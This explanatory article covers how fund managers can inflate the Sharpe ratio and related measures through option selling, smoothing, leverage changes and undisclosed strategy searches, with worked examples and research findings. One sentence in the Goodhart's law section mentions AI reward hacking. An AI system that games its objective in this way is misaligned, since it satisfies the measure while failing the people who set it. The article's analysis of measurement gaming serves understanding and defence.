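# Gaming the Sharpe ratio and other risk-adjusted performance measures

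## What the Sharpe ratio measures and what gaming it means

The Sharpe ratio measures investment performance by dividing an investment's average return above that of a riskless asset by the volatility of that excess return. Two funds with equal profits but unequal risks therefore receive different scores. The economist William Sharpe developed the ratio in 1966 to evaluate mutual fund managers. Investors now apply it to almost every kind of fund and trading strategy, and *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) calls it the most widely used statistic for comparing strategies.

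A manager who knows that investors will judge a fund by its Sharpe ratio can raise the ratio without benefiting them. The manager can sell insurance against market crashes, report smoothed returns, choose convenient prices for assets that rarely trade, change the fund's borrowing partway through the year, or show only the best of many strategies. Finance researchers call this gaming, or manipulating, the measure. In *Sharpe Point*, a Wall Street Journal article, Dugan (2005) quoted Sharpe as saying that "anybody can game this".

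### Computing the ratio

Suppose a fund returns 3.3%, −0.7%, 2.3%, 0.3% and 1.3% in five successive months, while US Treasury bills, the usual stand-in for a riskless asset, pay 0.3% a month. The fund's excess return each month is its return minus the Treasury bill return, so the five excess returns are 3%, −1%, 2%, 0% and 1%, and their mean is 1%.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, which measures how far they typically are from their mean. Here the deviations are 2, −2, 1, −1 and 0 percentage points, and their squares add up to 10. Dividing by four (one less than the number of observations, the standard correction for a small sample) gives a variance of 2.5. The volatility is the square root of that, 1.58, so the monthly Sharpe ratio is 1 divided by 1.58, or 0.63.

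Investors usually quote an annual Sharpe ratio. Over twelve months, the mean excess return grows about twelvefold. If monthly returns are independent, the variance grows twelvefold too, so the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √12, about 3.46. The Sharpe ratio therefore also grows by a factor of √12, from 0.63 a month to 2.19 a year.

Real returns often violate the independence condition. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 is correct only in very special circumstances. He found that it can overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, because good months in such funds tend to follow good months. The square-root rule can also understate the ratio. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagine a portfolio that returns 100%, −40%, 200% and −40% in a repeating cycle. If we ignore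 the riskless return, the mean is 55% and the standard deviation is 101%, so the ratio is 0.54 per period, which the rule would turn into 0.77 for two periods. But the actual two-period returns alternate between 20% and 80%, with a mean of 50%, a standard deviation of 30% and a ratio of 1.67.

Multiplying the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of observations gives the t-statistic, which statisticians use to test whether an average differs from zero. For the five months above, t is 0.63 times √5, or 1.41. The conventional threshold is about 2 in large samples and 2.8 in a sample of five, so a fund with this record may have no true excess return, despite its impressive annual ratio of 2.19.

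Pav distinguishes the Sharpe ratio computed from a record of returns from the signal-noise ratio, which uses the true, unobserved mean and standard deviation. A longer record makes the estimate more precise, but only slowly. With independent returns, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 1.0 after one year and 0.3 after ten. The US stock market had an annual ratio of 0.45 between 1926 and 2000, according to Goetzmann and colleagues. An investor would need about twenty years of data to distinguish a ratio of that size from zero.

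### Leverage and the related measures

Leverage is the size of a fund's positions relative to its own capital. A fund with $100 of capital that borrows another $100 and invests the whole $200 has a leverage of two. If it borrows at the riskless rate, every excess return doubles. The mean in the example rises from 1% to 2%, the standard deviation rises from 1.58% to 3.16%, and the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.63. Much of the ratio's appeal comes from this property, because an investor can pick the fund with the highest ratio and then decide how much risk to bear, by borrowing to hold more of the fund or by keeping some money in cash. But the property depends on constant leverage, so a fund that changes its leverage during the record can change its ratio.

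Several other measures compare a fund with a benchmark, usually a stock index. To illustrate them, suppose a fund has a mean excess return of 8% a year with a volatility of 10%, the benchmark has a mean excess return of 6% with a volatility of 15%, and the riskless rate is 3%. Suppose also that the fund tends to move by 0.5% when the benchmark moves by 1%.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for this fund |
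|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Mean excess return divided by volatility | 0.80 (benchmark: 0.40) |
| Beta | Typical move in the fund for each 1% move in the benchmark | 0.5 |
| Alpha (Jensen's alpha) | Mean excess return minus beta times the benchmark's mean excess return | 5% |
| Treynor ratio | Mean excess return divided by beta | 16% (benchmark: 6%) |
| Information ratio | Alpha divided by the volatility of the returns that the benchmark does not explain | 0.76 |
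| M-squared | Return the fund would have earned at the benchmark's volatility | 15% (benchmark: 9%) |

Definitions vary a little. For instance, Goetzmann and colleagues define the Treynor ratio as alpha divided by beta, and compute the information ratio from the plain difference between fund and benchmark returns.

These related measures can be gamed too. Alpha grows in proportion to leverage, so a manager with any positive alpha can double it by borrowing. The Treynor ratio divides by beta, so a manager can make the ratio as large as desired by bringing beta close to zero. M-squared is the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the benchmark's volatility, plus the riskless rate, so any trick that raises the Sharpe ratio also raises M-squared.

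### Why managers care about the score

Hedge funds are private investment pools that face few restrictions on what they may trade. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, describes a manager's typical pay as a fixed percentage of the fund's assets plus an incentive fee when returns exceed a set level. Both fees grow with the fund, and investors send money to funds with good records. The manager usually keeps the fees even if the record later proves illusory, because contracts that claw back earlier fees after later losses are fairly unusual, according to *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008).

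The best measurement of what a score is worth comes from mutual funds. Morningstar, an American research firm, rates funds from one to five stars on their past risk-adjusted returns, starting when a fund is three years old. In *Star power*, Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) studied 3,388 US stock funds from the late 1990s. They estimated that a first rating of five stars brought the average fund $26 million more than expected over the next six months, 53% above the normal inflow. At an annual fee of 1%, the extra money would earn the management company $260,000 a year. In a later version with more than 10,000 rating changes, Del Guercio and Tkac (2008) found that investors responded to changes in stars, not to changes in the underlying performance measures, so a fund just below a threshold has much to gain from a slightly better score.

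Investors have used the Sharpe ratio in the same way as star ratings. Lux (2002), in *Risk gets riskier*, reported that the largest US pension fund, CalPERS, used the ratio as its baseline measure of risk-adjusted return and that the oldest hedge fund database ranked funds by it. According to Dugan, the Art Institute of Chicago cited a fund's good Sharpe ratio to justify investing in it. In 2001, the museum sued the fund, a small one based in Texas, over losses of at least $20 million.

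### Options and skewness

Many ways of raising the ratio involve options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a certain date. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy at the strike. The buyer pays the seller a premium for this right.

When a stock index stands at 100, a one-year put with a strike of 80 is out of the money, meaning that using it today would bring the buyer nothing. Suppose the put sells for a premium of 1. If the index ends the year above 80, the put expires worthless and the seller keeps the 1. If the index ends at 60, the seller must pay 80 for something worth 60, and loses 19 after counting the premium. The seller has in effect insured the buyer against a crash. A fund that holds the index can also sell a call with a strike of 120, collecting a premium now in exchange for any gain above 120.

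Trades like these change the shape of a fund's return distribution. Skewness measures the asymmetry of that distribution and is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations most of the weight, so a few very large losses make skewness negative and a few very large gains make it positive.

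Two hypothetical funds show how different patterns of returns can produce the same Sharpe ratio. The first earns an excess return of 2% in nine months out of ten and loses 8% in the tenth. The second earns nothing in nine months and 10% in the tenth. Both have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3% (dividing by ten rather than nine), which gives a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33. Skewness is −2.7 for the first fund and +2.7 for the second. Most people would not regard these as the same investment, especially if the tenth month tends to coincide with a recession. A seller of crash insurance has a record like the first fund's.

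### What counts as gaming

A manager adds value by giving investors something they could not get themselves by holding public assets and options at market prices. Aragon and Ferson (2006), in *Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, compare the fund with a portfolio that has the same risk and other relevant characteristics but no contribution from the manager's ability. A skilled manager earns more than that portfolio, at least before fees. Gaming means raising the measured score through actions that add no value in this sense. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, applies a similar standard, under which a manager who has no special information and knows only which measure investors use should not be able to improve the result.

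Selling crash insurance can count as gaming even though the seller bears a real risk and earns genuine income for it. Investors who want that risk can sell the same options directly, without paying a hedge fund's fees, and the Sharpe ratio does not reveal the risk to those who want to avoid it. The argument is weaker for investors who have no access to options markets, since a fund that sells options at fair prices may give them exposure they could not otherwise get, though its higher Sharpe ratio is still not evidence of skill.

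The definition also does not depend on the manager's intent. Merger arbitrage funds buy shares in companies that have received a takeover offer, earn a modest profit when the deal closes and lose heavily when it fails. Goetzmann and colleagues point out that these returns resemble those of someone who has sold options. A manager can run such a fund for years without considering its Sharpe ratio, and the ratio will still overstate the fund's performance.

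Gaming the ratio is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. AI researchers use the term reward hacking when an AI system scores well on its stated objective but fails at what the objective was meant to capture.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can substantially affect the popular measures even when trading costs are high. They also identified conditions under which a manipulation-proof performance measure (MPPM), a score based on an investor's average utility, can exist.

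### When a high ratio is good evidence

A high Sharpe ratio is good evidence of a good investment if four conditions hold, and each of the main ways of gaming the ratio violates one of them.

The Sharpe ratio is a reliable measure only if volatility captures the risk. Volatility does so when returns follow a bell curve, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the probability of a loss of any size. It does not when a fund is exposed to rare, very large losses, some of which may not have happened yet. It also does not capture illiquidity, the danger of being unable to sell an asset when the money is needed.

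A Sharpe ratio is accurate only if the returns are calculated from real prices. Some funds hold assets that seldom trade, so their managers have to estimate what these are worth. Rácz describes how a manager can spread a loss over several months of reports. This leaves the average reported return unchanged but lowers the standard deviation of the reported returns, which raises the ratio.

The Sharpe ratio is a useful guide to a fund's future only if its investment policy is steady. After a lucky start, a manager can preserve a high ratio by moving the fund into riskless assets for the rest of the year, although investors would probably be better off with some risky assets. Goetzmann and colleagues show that after a bad start, a manager maximizes the ratio by increasing leverage. In either case, the mean and standard deviation mix returns from two policies, so neither is a good guide to how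 the fund will perform next.

Finally, the record must not have been selected through an undisclosed search. Pav notes that traders sometimes backtest thousands or millions of strategies, calculating what each would have earned on historical data, and are then disappointed by the one they select. The highest of many ratios is partly due to luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio accounts for this by testing a ratio against the best one that luck would produce, but calculating it requires the number of trials.

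These conditions hold better for some funds than for others, which explains much of the disagreement among experts about the ratio's worth. A diversified fund of heavily traded shares has market prices and few option-like positions, while a hedge fund may meet none of the conditions. Harry Kat, a hedge fund researcher whom Lux interviewed in 2002, called the Sharpe ratios of hedge funds meaningless, but said he would probably trust them for large, diversified portfolios of well-known companies. Sharpe told Lux that for hedge funds the ratio was still better than the average return alone, but he too thought it was not enough to choose a fund by.

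### Low scores for perfect foresight

The ratio can also be low for an extremely good strategy. Goetzmann and colleagues showed this with imaginary stock analysts who have perfect foresight within their own industry. Such an analyst knows whether General Motors will do better than Ford over the coming year, but not whether either will do better than Intel.

Using US data from 1981 to 1999, they sorted companies into broad industries and left out very small firms and shares priced below $5. At the start of each year, each analyst buys the half of the industry that will do better and sells short the half that will do worse, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. The analyst's return is the difference between the two halves' returns, so it is positive every year by construction. It was usually between 20% and 140%, and averaged about 64% for a typical industry.

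No real investor could approach such results, yet the Sharpe ratios were modest. Foresight about utilities produced a ratio of not much more than 2.5, and five of the industry portfolios had ratios not significantly above 3. A fund that employed a perfect analyst in every industry and divided its capital equally among them would have reached only 4.26. Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, had a ratio of up to 4.35 before it collapsed in 1998.

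The reason is that the denominator, the standard deviation, rises with an unexpectedly large gain just as it does with a loss. The analyst's gains vary because the gap between the good and bad companies in an industry is wider in some years than in others. The Sortino ratio avoids this fault by counting only downside deviations, but Frank Sortino, who developed it, told Dugan that its use for hedge funds was misleading too.

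Goetzmann and colleagues concluded that realistic Sharpe ratios for buy-and-hold strategies in shares range from about −5 to +5. They report that more frequent foresight or narrower industries would widen this range only slightly. The range does not apply to all trading, because a firm that makes thousands of small, independent bets a day can exceed 5 without gaming the measure. But if an ordinary stock fund has a ratio near the top of the range, that should prompt questions about how the manager achieved it.

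The example also suggests a way to raise the ratio. Suppose an analyst earns 20%, 60% and 140% in three successive years. The mean is 73%, the standard deviation 61%, and the ratio 1.2. If the analyst throws away everything above 25% each year, the returns become 20%, 25% and 25%, and the ratio rises to 8.1, although the investors have lost two-thirds of their gains. A real manager can get much the same effect by selling call options, which gives up the highest returns in exchange for a premium.

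## Selling tail risk: the payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio

A manager who sells calls to raise the Sharpe ratio can also sell puts, which brings in more premium in exchange for larger losses in a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues worked out which combination of these trades maximises the Sharpe ratio for a manager who can't predict returns. Its payoff has capped gains and, under standard assumptions, a long tail of losses. How much it raises the ratio depends mainly on the prices the manager can get for the options.

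### Risk-neutral probabilities

The derivation treats the future as a list of possible states, such as a crash month, a dull month and a good month. If the probability of a crash next month is 5%, a ticket that pays $1 in a crash and nothing otherwise pays 5 cents on average. Investors may still pay 10 cents for it, because the dollar would arrive when their other investments had lost money. For the opposite reason, a ticket that pays $1 in a good month sells for less than its average payoff.

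Someone who buys one ticket for every state is certain to receive $1, so if we ignore interest, the ticket prices must add up to $1, just as probabilities add up to one. Economists call these prices risk-neutral probabilities because, if they were the true probabilities, every ticket would be a fair bet for a buyer who did not care about risk. If p is the true probability of a state and q is its risk-neutral probability, q/p measures how expensive insurance against that state is. For the crash ticket, q/p is 2, so buyers pay twice what they get back on average.

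Nobody trades such tickets directly, but options can substitute for them. Guasoni and Mayerhofer (2020), in *Options Portfolio Selection*, use a result from the 1970s that the prices of calls at every strike determine q for every level of the underlying asset. A manager with access to enough strikes can build almost any payoff pattern.

### Deriving the best payoff

Let x be the portfolio's excess return in a given state. An excess return requires no money up front, because the manager can borrow the cost of the portfolio at the riskless rate. Its value at market prices must therefore be zero, so Σqx = 0, where the sum is over all states.

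Leverage does not affect the Sharpe ratio, so we can fix the mean excess return at any positive number m. The portfolio with the lowest variance then has the highest ratio. With the mean fixed, it also has the lowest average squared excess return, so we minimize Σpx² subject to Σpx = m and Σqx = 0.

The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here λ and γ, and sets the derivative with respect to each x to zero. This gives px − λp + γq = 0, or x = λ − γ(q/p). Putting this expression back into the two constraints gives λ − γ = m and λ = γΣ(q²/p), so γ = m/(Σ(q²/p) − 1). The variance works out to γm. The squared Sharpe ratio is m² divided by the variance, or m/γ, and the solution is:

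S² = Σ(q²/p) − 1

x = m + (m/S²)(1 − q/p)

The portfolio earns less than its average in states where insurance is expensive (q/p above 1) and more than its average in states where insurance is cheap. In effect, the manager sells the insurance that is priced highest relative to the probability of a payout.

### An example with three states

Suppose crash, dull and good months have true probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and risk-neutral probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Then Σ(q²/p) is 0.200 + 0.556 + 0.320, or 1.076, so S² is 0.076 and the highest possible monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.27. For a mean excess return of 1%, m/S² is 13.2%. The return in a crash is 1% + 13.2% × (1 − 2), or −12.2%. The table compares this payoff with a stock index that has the same mean.

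| | p | q | q/p | Index | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash month | 5% | 10% | 2.00 | −7.5% | −12.2% |
| Dull month | 45% | 50% | 1.11 | −2.5% | −0.5% |
| Good month | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Mean | | | | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Standard deviation | | | | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | | | | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Skewness | | | | −0.3 | −2.2 |

Compared with the index, the best payoff returns 1.4 percentage points less in good months, 4.7 points less in crashes and 2.0 points more in dull months. The average return is unchanged, so the ratio rises only because the standard deviation falls. Returns in the two common states, good and dull months, are closer together, which lowers the standard deviation by more than the deeper crash raises it.

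These ratios include the crash at its true frequency, but a short record may not contain a crash. In this example, the chance of twelve months without one is 54%. Over months without a crash, the best payoff has a ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.39 for the index. So a manager who sells crash insurance can expect a slightly higher ratio than the index in the long run, and a much higher one until the first crash.

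### What one or two options can do

Goetzmann and colleagues applied the same method to a stock index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%, when the riskless rate is 5%. They assumed that the index is lognormally distributed, meaning the logarithm of its value follows a bell curve. They priced the options with the Black-Scholes formula, which gives what an option should cost if the asset's volatility is constant and known. The ratios below are for returns measured once a year.

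| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Index alone | 0.631 |
| Index, minus 0.84 calls with a strike 1% above today's index | 0.731 |
| Index, minus 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above and 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below | 0.743 |
| Best payoff possible with any number of options | 0.748 |

A single option therefore gives the manager 86% of the possible improvement, and two options give 96%. The strike does not have to be exact, since calls with strikes about 5% to either side still produce ratios of 0.716 and 0.694. The manager can replace the calls in the second row with puts and get the same ratio, because holding an asset and selling a call on it has the same payoff as holding cash and selling a put at the same strike.

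Suppose a fund puts $100 in the index and sells the calls and puts in the third row. At Black-Scholes prices it collects about $4.70 in premiums, which grow to $4.90 with interest. If the index ends the year where it began, the fund gains 5%. If the index rises by 30%, the fund gains only 21%. If the index falls by 22%, the fund loses 43%, because it must pay $10 on each of its 2.58 puts on top of its loss on the index. Under these assumptions, the index falls that far about one year in 200.

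The formula for x limits the gain. Prices cannot be negative, so q/p cannot fall below zero and x cannot exceed m + m/S², which is about 31% above the riskless rate in the index example. But q/p has no upper limit. The further the index falls, the more investors pay for protection relative to the probability of such a fall, so the loss on the best payoff keeps growing. The best payoff beats the index only when the index returns between about −4% and 25%, which happens just under 60% of the time. Its skewness is −2.7, compared with +0.5 for the index.

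The payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio has a ceiling under any distribution, but it doesn't always have a long left tail. Goetzmann and colleagues also tried a log-Laplace distribution, in which extreme returns are more common. Under that distribution, q/p stops rising once the index has fallen far enough, so the best payoff also has a floor. A manager who wants the highest Sharpe ratio sells crash insurance because q/p is usually highest in a crash.

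Hedge fund fees push investors' returns toward the same shape. An incentive fee of 20% gives the manager a fifth of any gains and none of the losses, so the investors have in effect sold the manager a fifth of a call option on the fund. If the manager also sells puts, the investors' returns after fees come close to the payoff that maximises the Sharpe ratio. The Texas fund that lost the Art Institute of Chicago's money charged an incentive fee and sold puts. Its manager promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks dropped by more than 30%.

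### Why fair prices limit the gain

The increase from 0.631 to 0.748 is sizeable. The index alone would need an expected return about two percentage points higher to reach the same ratio. But the example uses a high expected return and annual measurement, and both make gaming more effective. With monthly returns on the same index, the best payoff raises the monthly ratio only from 0.192 to 0.194. Over a month, the index seldom moves far from its average. Within that narrow range, the best payoff is almost a straight line in the index return, so holding the index is nearly optimal.

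How much profit a manager has to give up to maximise the Sharpe ratio also depends on how often investors measure returns. If a fund has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the manager maximises it by giving up monthly returns beyond 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and investors lose 5% of the fund's return. If investors judge the same fund on annual returns, the manager maximises the ratio by giving up everything above 1.14 standard deviations *below* the mean, and investors lose more than 60% of the return.

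More generally, the maximum Sharpe ratio equals the standard deviation of q/p across the states. If options and the index carried no risk premium, q would equal p in every state and, as Guasoni and Mayerhofer point out, the maximum would be zero. They also extend the problem to options on several assets. The best portfolio then sometimes includes purchased options that lose money on average, because they hedge the options sold.

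In *Performance Maximization of Actively Managed Funds*, Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2010) asked how convincingly an unskilled manager can imitate one who beats a benchmark. The strategy that maximizes the information ratio again holds the benchmark and sells out-of-the-money options on it, with more puts than calls. Its alpha is positive on average because a straight line fitted to its curved payoff has a positive intercept.

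Selling options at Black-Scholes prices, however, imitates skill poorly. Using the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as the benchmark, Guasoni and colleagues calculated that the alpha would take 1,803 years of monthly returns to become statistically significant. With quarterly or semiannual returns, it would still take hundreds of years. Over any realistic period, the measured alpha is about as likely to be negative as positive. So a manager who sells options at fair prices cannot count on looking skilled, though some of the many who try it will look skilled by luck.

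The result changes when options are overpriced. An option's implied volatility is the volatility at which the Black-Scholes formula gives the option's market price. Between 1990 and 2005, the implied volatility of S&P 500 options averaged 19%, while the index's actual volatility was 16%. At those volatilities, someone who sold a one-month option with a strike at the current index level collected about 2.2% of the index for an option worth about 1.8%.

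Guasoni and colleagues estimated that the best option-selling strategy would have had an expected t-statistic of 5.8 over those sixteen years, far above the conventional threshold of about 2. A simpler strategy, which holds the S&P 500 and sells a new one-month call on it every month, actually achieved 2.2. The best strategy's expected t-statistic fell from 14 in the first five years, when implied volatility was 39% higher than actual volatility, to 1.5 in the last part of the sample.

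### Returns from selling real options

Studies of actual option prices confirm that sellers used to earn a great deal. Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Expected Option Returns*, studied straddles, which combine a put and a call with the same strike and so pay off after a large move in either direction. They built the straddles to have a beta of zero, so that the buyer was not betting on the direction of the market. Sellers gained an average of 3.15% a week with a weekly volatility of 19%, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.19, more than double that of the stock market.

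Santa-Clara and Saretto (2004), in *Option Strategies*, examined 35 strategies using options on S&P 500 futures from 1985 to 2001, a period that includes the crash of October 1987. Selling puts that were 10% out of the money and about 45 days from expiry earned 59 cents a month for every dollar of premium. This strategy's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.36, compared with 0.19 for the index. In the worst month, the seller lost 20 times the premium. Selling strangles, which combine an out-of-the-money put with an out-of-the-money call, had a monthly Sharpe ratio of up to 0.55.

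The statistical evidence for individual strategies is weaker than these ratios suggest. Option returns are so irregular that Santa-Clara and Saretto found a ratio significantly higher than the market's for only two of the 35 strategies, both strangles.

### Whether the premium is fair pay

A natural objection is that option sellers are being compensated for risk. They lose money in crashes, when losses hurt most, and should earn more than the riskless rate for accepting that. Insurance companies also earn more in premiums than they pay out, and this is not considered gaming. Much of the research on option returns takes this view. For example, Doshi, Jacobs and Sert (2026), in *The Leverage Effect and Expected Option Returns*, model the returns as compensation for the risk that the market will fall and the risk that it will become more volatile.

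Santa-Clara and Saretto tested whether crash risk could explain the premium. They calculated how many options a fairly risk-averse investor would have wanted to sell, given the historical returns. The investor still wanted to sell puts when they added extra copies of October 1987 to the data, making three such crashes in less than 17 years. They estimated that option prices implied a crash probability of about 2.5% a month, compared with 0.3% based on US stock returns since the early 1800s.

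This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it is not conclusive. Investors may care about crashes more than the model allows for, or may have reasonably feared something worse than the 1987 crash. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes note that a proper test would need a model of the whole economy, which is extremely hard to build. Crash risk also does not obviously explain why buyers of out-of-the-money calls have lost money too, which *Pricing of Volatility and Jump Risks in the Cross-Section* describes as contrary to standard theory.

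More recent work suggests that much of the premium came from the options market itself. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) built synthetic options, which copy the payoff of an option by trading the index every day. The synthetic options had a correlation above 90% with real ones and protected against every crash since 1926. If stock investors in general were willing to overpay for such protection, the synthetic options should have had negative alphas, as real ones did, but their alphas were close to zero for the whole century.

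Dew-Becker and Giglio attribute the difference to dealers, the firms that make a market in options. Dealers sold more options than they bought, and charged extra because they could not hedge the risk reliably. To hedge the puts they have sold, dealers sell index futures as the market falls. An earlier version of the paper, *Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options* (2023), reports that S&P 500 futures sometimes traded 20% below the index during the 1987 crash, which would have made this hedge ruinously expensive. In 2008, the gap was never more than about 5%.

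As hedging became easier, the premium shrank. Since about 2010, the alphas of real index options have been indistinguishable from zero. Dew-Becker and Giglio acknowledge that the argument from synthetic options depends on some strong assumptions about how investors value risk from day to day, but the decline in the premium can be seen in the returns on real options without those assumptions. A manager who starts selling index options now should not expect the ratios of the 1980s and 1990s.

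Whether the old premium was fair compensation for the risk or a mispricing matters mainly to investors deciding whether they want the exposure. Either way, earning it was not evidence of a manager's skill, since investors could have sold the same options themselves.

### Trading costs and margin calls

Selling the options oneself was also less profitable than the raw returns suggest, because dealers buy at a lower price than they sell at. In Santa-Clara and Saretto's data, this gap averaged more than 10% of the option's price. It reduced the return from selling short-dated straddles with a strike at the current index level by 4.9 percentage points a month, and it made the Sharpe ratios for selling longer-dated straddles and strangles negative.

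Margin is a bigger obstacle. An option seller must keep a deposit with a broker as security, and the required amount rises as the position loses money. Under the rules in the study, the seller of an S&P 500 put had to deposit the put's current price plus 15% of the index, less the amount by which the put was out of the money, with a minimum of the put's price plus 10% of the strike.

Suppose the index is at 100 and a put with a strike of 90 sells for 0.50. The seller must deposit 9.50, or 19 times the premium. If the index falls to 90 and the put costs 3, the required deposit rises to 16.50. A seller who cannot meet the margin call for the extra 7 loses the position, even if the market recovers the next day. After the market fell sharply in October 1997, the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer wrote to his investors that one more day might have saved his funds from liquidation.

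Santa-Clara and Saretto simulated an investor who chose the best mix of stocks, riskless assets and sold options each month, without borrowing to meet margin calls. To meet them, the investor sold riskless assets first, then stocks, and closed the option position when both ran out. One of the best strategies, selling strangles 5% out of the money, earned 2.7% a month without these constraints but lost 1.0% a month with them. Under the constraints, selling straddles had the highest return, 0.9% a month, but after trading costs its monthly Sharpe ratio was only about 0.03.

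*An Empirical Portfolio Perspective on Option Pricing Anomalies* (Driessen and Maenhout, 2007) reached a more favorable conclusion, finding that investors with standard risk aversion always gained from selling out-of-the-money S&P 500 puts and straddles, even after correcting for costs, margin and the possibility of unseen crashes. The two studies may differ mainly in position size. Santa-Clara and Saretto's investor chose how much to sell without considering margin and then ran out of money at the worst moments, whereas someone who sold less would have survived more of them.

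Margin calls therefore limit how aggressively a manager can sell options, but they do not prevent gaming. A manager can sell calls on shares the fund already owns without posting additional margin, because the fund can deliver the shares if the buyer exercises the option. In the example from Goetzmann and colleagues, selling these calls provides most of the possible improvement in the Sharpe ratio.

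### Covered-call funds

A covered call combines holding an asset with selling calls on it. In Santa-Clara and Saretto's data, covered calls on the S&P 500 earned about the same average return as the index, but their monthly volatility was between 2.7% and 3.5%, compared with 4.3% for the index, so their Sharpe ratios were higher. Investors in the covered calls gave up large gains but kept nearly all of the risk of large losses.

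Ordinary savers can now buy this strategy through exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like company shares. Peters-Golden (2026), in *Covered Call ETFs Have Boomed*, describes these funds as a big part of the ETF market, and Chang (2026), in *Covered Call ETFs 2.0*, reported in July that their growth had not slowed. Some funds sell calls on an index, and others on a single company's stock.

These funds usually attract investors by offering a high yield, not a high Sharpe ratio, but the yield can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a fund owns a volatile stock at $100 and sells a one-month call with a strike of $105 for $3. If it collects and pays out the same premium every month, it can advertise a yield of 36% a year. If the stock rises to $120 in the first month, the fund has $108, including the premium. If the stock falls to $80, it has $83. The advertised yield is the same in both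 cases, so it doesn't show whether the investor has made money.

Ptak (2026), writing for Morningstar in *These ETFs Made a Bundle. For Their Managers*, found that investors in single-stock funds had little to show for their money. He describes rampant chasing by investors and poor dollar-weighted returns, which give more weight to periods when the fund held more money. Kiplinger's *Covered-Call ETFs Promise Higher Yield, But Here's What You Actually Give Up* (2026) advises people who want income to compare funds by total return potential, fees and tax efficiency instead of yield.

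## Why a clean track record cannot rule out hidden tail risk

A covered-call fund publishes its strategy, so an investor can estimate what it would lose in a crash. But according to *The Hedge Fund Game*, many hedge funds keep their positions and strategies secret and have to provide only regular audited statements of gains and losses. An investor who sees only those statements may be unable to tell a skilled manager from a seller of crash insurance until a crash comes.

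### Too few crashes to measure

Suppose a fund's excess return averages 1% in ordinary months, with a standard deviation of 1%, but the fund loses 40% in one month out of fifty. In the long run, its mean excess return is only 0.18% a month and its volatility is 5.8%, so its annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.1. But the fund has a 48% chance of getting through its first three years without a crash, in which case its Sharpe ratio for those years will be about 3.5.

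The usual statistical test misses the problem because it estimates volatility from the same three years. The t-statistic is about 6, above the conventional threshold of 2. If the crash comes in the 37th month, measured volatility rises from 1% to nearly 7% and the Sharpe ratio falls below zero.

Economists call this a peso problem. Mexico kept the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar from 1954 to 1976, while peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest compensated savers for the risk of a devaluation, which came in 1976, but anyone who studied only the years before it would have concluded that savers earned the extra interest without taking any risk. Goetzmann and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects any part of the investment industry that rewards high Sharpe ratios. It can even affect a whole market, because a market that shuts down after a large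 enough loss will tend to have a high ratio while it exists.

More data reduces the uncertainty about tail risk, but very slowly. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, considered a disaster with a true probability of 5% a year. After T years, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.05 × 0.95/T), so it takes 475 years to bring the error down to one percentage point. A record without a crash also doesn't prove that crashes are very rare. Even if the chance of a crash were 8% a month, one fund in twenty would get through three years without one.

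Spreading money across many funds may reduce risk less than their records suggest. Lo describes two funds whose returns are unrelated except when the same shock hits both in a crisis, which has a probability of 0.1%. If the variance of the shock is ten times that of each fund's own returns, the correlation between the funds is 91% in a crisis but less than 1% overall. Hedge fund returns from 1996 to 1999 also behaved differently in rising and falling markets. An index of funds that invested in emerging-market stocks typically gained only 0.16% when the S&P 500 rose by 1%, but lost 1.49% when it fell by 1%.

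### How to copy a skilled manager

An unskilled manager can exploit the small-sample problem. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) calculated how much such a manager can earn by imitating a skilled one. Their proof, from the earlier *Hedge Fund Game*, uses a binary put, an option that pays $1 if a stock index ends below the strike and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a fund has $100 in riskless assets, and its manager wants to report an excess return of 4% this year. If we ignore interest, the manager can sell 104 binary puts at 3.85 cents each and collect $4. The fund then holds $104, exactly enough to pay $1 on every put. The fund keeps the $104 if the index ends above the strike, but if the index ends below it, the fund pays out everything and the investors lose all their money.

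The bet is fair if the price of each put equals the probability that it pays out. The fund then survives the year with probability 1/1.04, or 96.2%, and its expected value is still $100. The manager has added no value, but has an 82% chance (1/1.04 to the fifth power) of reporting five perfect years in a row. Over those years the measured volatility is zero, so the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite. The true volatility is 20% a year, similar to that of the stock market, and the true Sharpe ratio is zero. Measures that penalise tail losses do no better on this record, because it contains no such losses.

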